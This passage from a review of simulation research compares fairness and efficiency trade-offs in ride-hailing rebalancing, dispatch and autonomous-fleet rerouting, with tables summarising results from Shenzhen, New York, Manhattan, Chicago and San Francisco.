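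The car-sharing planner has an advantage over a dispatcher because it can see all of the day's trip requests before choosing which to accept. Zhou and colleagues found the Vienna trade-offs with a fast approximate method, so better designs may exist.

### Ride-hailing with vehicles in every zone

A planner can try to keep a free vehicle near every potential customer instead of measuring service rates. Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2025) trained a program to move empty cars around central Shenzhen in *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee*. They simulated 18,000 vehicles between 4 pm and 10 pm, estimated demand from 2016 taxi records, and divided the area into 471 usable zones about 550 metres wide.

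The program maximises vehicle use, subject to a minimum spread of free vehicles. It measures spread by entropy, which is highest when the vehicles are evenly distributed. Requiring half of the maximum entropy increased the share of zones with at least one free vehicle and, in the best case, reduced vehicle use by less than 5%. The reduction in vehicle use became large only when the required spread was very high.

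One free vehicle guarantees little service when a hundred people want a ride. Jusup and colleagues showed this by simulating a sudden crowd, as after a concert, in four outlying zones. With 1,300 extra requests, the policies with a spread requirement served between 70% and 85% of requests there. Fleets that stayed put or followed conventional planning methods served only 30% to 40%, and the policy trained without the spread requirement did worst. With 5,200 requests, every policy served fewer than half. Spreading vehicles can therefore protect quiet areas against unexpected demand, even though the program does not optimise their service rates.

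### Waiting times and delays

Other studies compare how long people wait or travel. *HCRide* (Jiang, Yang and Wang, 2025) used ride-hailing data from Shenzhen and New York to train a dispatcher that assigns passengers to drivers. The dispatcher is meant to keep waits short and similar within each region and hour, while limiting how often it sends drivers to areas they dislike. Compared with earlier methods, it improved fairness between regions by about 5% in both cities, and overall efficiency by about 2%.

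Under this definition of fairness, a region that drivers avoid can have long waits and still count as fairly served, because its target waiting time rises with the number of passengers per driver who prefers to work there. The reward also penalises any departure from the target, including early arrivals. Jiang and colleagues therefore measured something closer to conformity with expected waits than to the position of the worst-off region. Efficiency and fairness both improved, so the comparison shows the benefit of a better algorithm but doesn't measure how much efficiency is lost by pursuing fairness.

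A similar question arises about traffic delays with autonomous fleets. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places*, simulated taxi trips on the road networks of Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco. They compared each trip's duration with the time it would take on empty roads, adjusted for trip length, and measured how much the average slowdown varied between the zones where trips began.

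The table compares two methods with GLC, an existing system that coordinates vehicles without a fairness rule. The first is a priority rule inspired by max-min fairness, under which the vehicle that is furthest behind goes first when several compete for the same road space. The second is SPARE, the paper's own method, which regularly finds the most delayed vehicles and sends them around places where traffic has recently been waiting. Lower numbers are better.

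| City | Extra travel time: GLC | Priority rule | SPARE | Variation between zones: GLC | Priority rule | SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 257% | 293% | 181% | 1.01 | 1.32 | 0.56 |
| Chicago | 1,463% | 1,622% | 1,436% | 4.54 | 5.05 | 4.16 |
| San Francisco | 310% | 341% | 303% | 1.23 | 1.28 | 1.20 |

The priority rule made travel slower and less equal in all three cities. It changes who moves first in a traffic jam but does not shorten the jam. In Manhattan, the average slowdown in the worst-served origin zone was 3.4 times that in the best-served zone under the priority rule, 2.4 times under GLC and 2.0 times under SPARE.

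Hu and colleagues also tested the parts of SPARE separately. In Manhattan, choosing delayed vehicles at random worked almost as well as choosing the most delayed, while ignoring congestion when picking new routes removed nearly all of the benefit. In Chicago, however, choosing the most delayed vehicles mattered for total travel time. Much of the gain in fairness therefore came from using the roads more efficiently. More efficient use of vans was likewise a large part of why the trained delivery policies beat the cap.

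### Which results are comparable

| Study | Groups compared | Objective | Result for the worse-off | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Two delivery regions | Total service and lowest rate | Lowest rate up by 0.05 to 0.41 | 0.5% to 6.2% fewer deliveries |
| Zhou and colleagues | Low-energy and high-energy trips | Revenue and lowest rate | Lowest rate up from 0.62–0.66 to 0.69–0.77 | About 3% to 14% less revenue |
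| Jusup and colleagues | 471 city zones | Vehicle use with a minimum spread | More zones with a free vehicle | Under 5% less vehicle use in the best case |
| Jiang and colleagues | Passengers by region and hour | Short waits close to a target | Fairness between regions up by about 5% | Efficiency up by about 2% |
| Hu and colleagues, SPARE | Zones where trips begin | Less delay through rerouting | Variation between zones down by 3% to 45% | Extra travel time down by 2% to 30% |

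Only the delivery and car-sharing studies measure the lowest service rate, and only they estimate the loss from raising it. The delivery study reports that loss in deliveries, and the car-sharing study reports it in revenue. The number of car-sharing trips is more comparable to deliveries than revenue is, and in Vienna it changed by no more than about 6% in either direction, similar to the losses in the delivery simulations. Both studies compare only two groups, so they provide little evidence about a city with dozens of regions, where the theoretical limit on the loss is much higher.

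The last two studies in the table compare algorithms that differ in more than their fairness objective, so their efficiency gains are not evidence that fairness can be added without reducing efficiency. The taxi tests by Tu and colleagues, on simulated New York networks of 15 and four zones, concern fairness between drivers rather than between regions.

All of these results come from simulations or planning models rather than tests on a working service. Some of the assumptions would be hard to meet in practice. Jusup and colleagues assume that every driver goes where the program sends them, and acknowledge that this is not true of human drivers. As a stress test, Hu and colleagues start all trips at the same moment. Zhou and colleagues start each day with every car fully charged.

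The nearest field evidence is Chicago's scooter rule, which set a minimum number of vehicles in priority areas and not a minimum service rate.
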